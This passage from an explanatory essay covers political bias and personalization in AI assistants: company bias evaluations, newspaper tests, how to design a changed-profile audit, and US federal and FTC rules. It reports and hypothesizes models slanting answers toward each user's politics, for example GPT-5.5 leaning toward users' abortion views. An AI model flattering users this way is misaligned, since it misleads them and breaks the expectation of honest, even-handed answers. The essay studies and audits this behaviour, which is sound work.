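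The tiers and levels don't determine whether facts must stay the same for everyone, so somebody has to decide where that rule belongs. If it is in the user's tier, the user can switch it off, which is close to OpenAI's honesty default. If it is in the company's tier, neither users nor outside developers can change it, which is roughly Anthropic's approach. If governments enforced it, companies couldn't drop it either, but officials would have to judge which claims are true. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture a body with that power. For most factual questions, the company's tier seems the best place for the rule.

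### Testing for political bias

OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Cornelißen points out that only actual use can show how closely they do. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an early test from February 2025 on challenging prompts, which models helped to write and experts reviewed. OpenAI's models followed the Spec significantly better than in May 2024, but the company still saw a lot of room for improvement.

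In October 2025, OpenAI published a narrower evaluation of political bias. It used about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model graded the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to engage without good reason.

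The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than their predecessors. They stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed more bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias.

That last figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics. Tests limited to political questions give very different results. In June 2026, *The Washington Post* put such questions to six models and asked for 30-word answers. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80 percent of the time and only right-leaning ones once, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time and both sides otherwise. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of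 its answers. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments 40 percent of the time and only right-leaning ones 33 percent of the time.

GPT-5.5's single right-leaning answer made up 3 percent of its total, so the test had only about 30 questions, too few for small differences between models to mean much. Thirty words also leave little room to present two sides, although Gemini usually did. The newspaper left personalization settings off, so its results describe only the models' default behavior.

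OpenAI's evaluation comes closer to testing personalization, because a charged question reveals something about the person asking it. But the political cue is in the question itself, so a model could pass by detecting loaded wording and still slant its answer to a neutral question when its memory includes the user's party.

Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposite political sides. For example, one might ask for an essay in favor of a policy and the other for an essay against it. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally thorough and engaged.

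| Model | Pairs handled even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Companies have since replaced these models. One of Anthropic's own models also did the grading, so differences of a point or two don't matter much, though Llama 4 clearly lagged behind. (Anthropic also tried other graders and reported broadly similar results.)

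Paired prompts are a good way to test explicit requests. A high score shows that a conservative and a progressive who each ask for help with an essay about a policy will get help of similar quality, but the test doesn't cover how the assistant answers their ordinary questions about that policy.

### Changing only the user

To test for inferred personalization, an auditor has to keep the question, model and settings the same and change only the information the model has about the user. Suppose a grader scores answers from −1 (entirely left-leaning) through 0 (balanced) to +1 (entirely right-leaning). The table shows invented scores for three assistants, each with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users.

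| Assistant | Score with Democrats | Score with Republicans | Average | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced with everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slanted the same way for everyone | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Agrees with each user | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

An auditor needs to measure both the average and the gap to catch both faults. The third assistant looks neutral on average, and it could also get a perfect score on paired prompts by helping both sides with equal enthusiasm. The second assistant's slant doesn't show up in the gap.

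Timoneda's audit, which used scripted users, comes closest to such a test. GPT-5.5 leaned toward the user's side on abortion, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's default of objectivity, since a user who states a view isn't asking the model to agree. GPT-5.5 was also the most one-sided model in the *Post*'s test, which suggests that a model can have a slant of its own and still shift its answers toward the user's view.

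The test needs enough answers to separate a real difference from chance. Suppose an auditor collects n answers for each of two profiles and counts how many take a left-leaning position. If the true rate is about half for both, chance alone will usually produce a gap of up to

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}}$$

With 50 answers per profile, this is about 20 percentage points, so a moderate slant could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 answers, it is about 4 points.

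The auditor also needs comparison runs to separate the possible causes of a change in the model's answers. One set should include an irrelevant profile, because some models become more agreeable after any added context. Another should include an explicit request, such as "answer from a Democratic perspective." OpenAI's rules allow the model to change its answer in response to that request, but not merely because the user is a Democrat.

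Some differences between the answers given to different profiles are legitimate. For example, a parent whose child is on chemotherapy should get different vaccine advice, so the auditor has to decide in advance which profile details should affect the answer. The test also can't show which of two conflicting answers is correct. A profile pasted into a prompt may not work like the memory of a commercial assistant, which selects what to store and when to use it. The developers could test their real memory systems more easily than outsiders can, but neither company's 2025 evaluation gave the model a stored profile.

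### Federal rules in the United States

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools," as the *Post* quotes the order. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user."

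This exception permits some personalization, although the order doesn't use that word. A federal employee who asks for a progressive reading of rent caps has prompted the slant. If the model instead infers her politics from old chats and slants its answer to match, it is much less clear that she prompted it. A developer could argue that a memory page makes the slant "readily accessible," but the page doesn't show how the answer was slanted.

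The ban also applies only to what developers intentionally encode. It might not cover a model that learned from users' ratings to agree with them, even if the model gave Democrats and Republicans opposite answers. The truthfulness requirement would still apply to the model's factual claims.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance requiring agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts and obtain basic documentation about a model and its acceptable uses. Agencies also need a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For some purchases, they can ask for more, such as details of system prompts and bias evaluations. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a separate rule for memories or inferred profiles. An agency could ask a vendor for the results of a changed-profile test, but it doesn't have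 to.

Neither document regulates an assistant that people use at home, where political personalization may matter more. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)*, an opinion piece, describes a California Democrat choosing among 61 candidates for governor in 2026. He uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates fit his values, and it helped him narrow the choice to two. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules allow this advice, which he had explicitly requested and which was based on his own values. It would have been different if he had asked for a neutral summary of the candidates and his past chats had shaped it.

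On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that would cover consumer products. Under it, companies that steer chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be deceiving consumers. A company that secretly instructed its model to favor one political party would be an obvious target. The policy might not cover an assistant that agreed with every user without disclosing it, because its developer would be trying to please people rather than promote an ideology. The agency might have a simpler case if the company had advertised that assistant as neutral.

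The New Republic objects that the Trump administration, which has repeatedly attacked AI companies as "woke," would decide what counts as ideological. Any government that enforced such a policy would have the same power. A published test that anyone could repeat would leave officials less discretion than a general ban on ideology.

In December 2026, Vice President JD Vance urged Congress to legislate, warning that progressive developers will "embed their worldview" in every answer. The New Republic's *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* replies that there is no evidence they are doing this deliberately. The *Post*'s results are consistent with either view, since a leaning can come from training data without anyone intending it. The Decoder does suspect intent on trans rights, where Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position that matched Elon Musk's, even though it leaned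 left more often than right overall.
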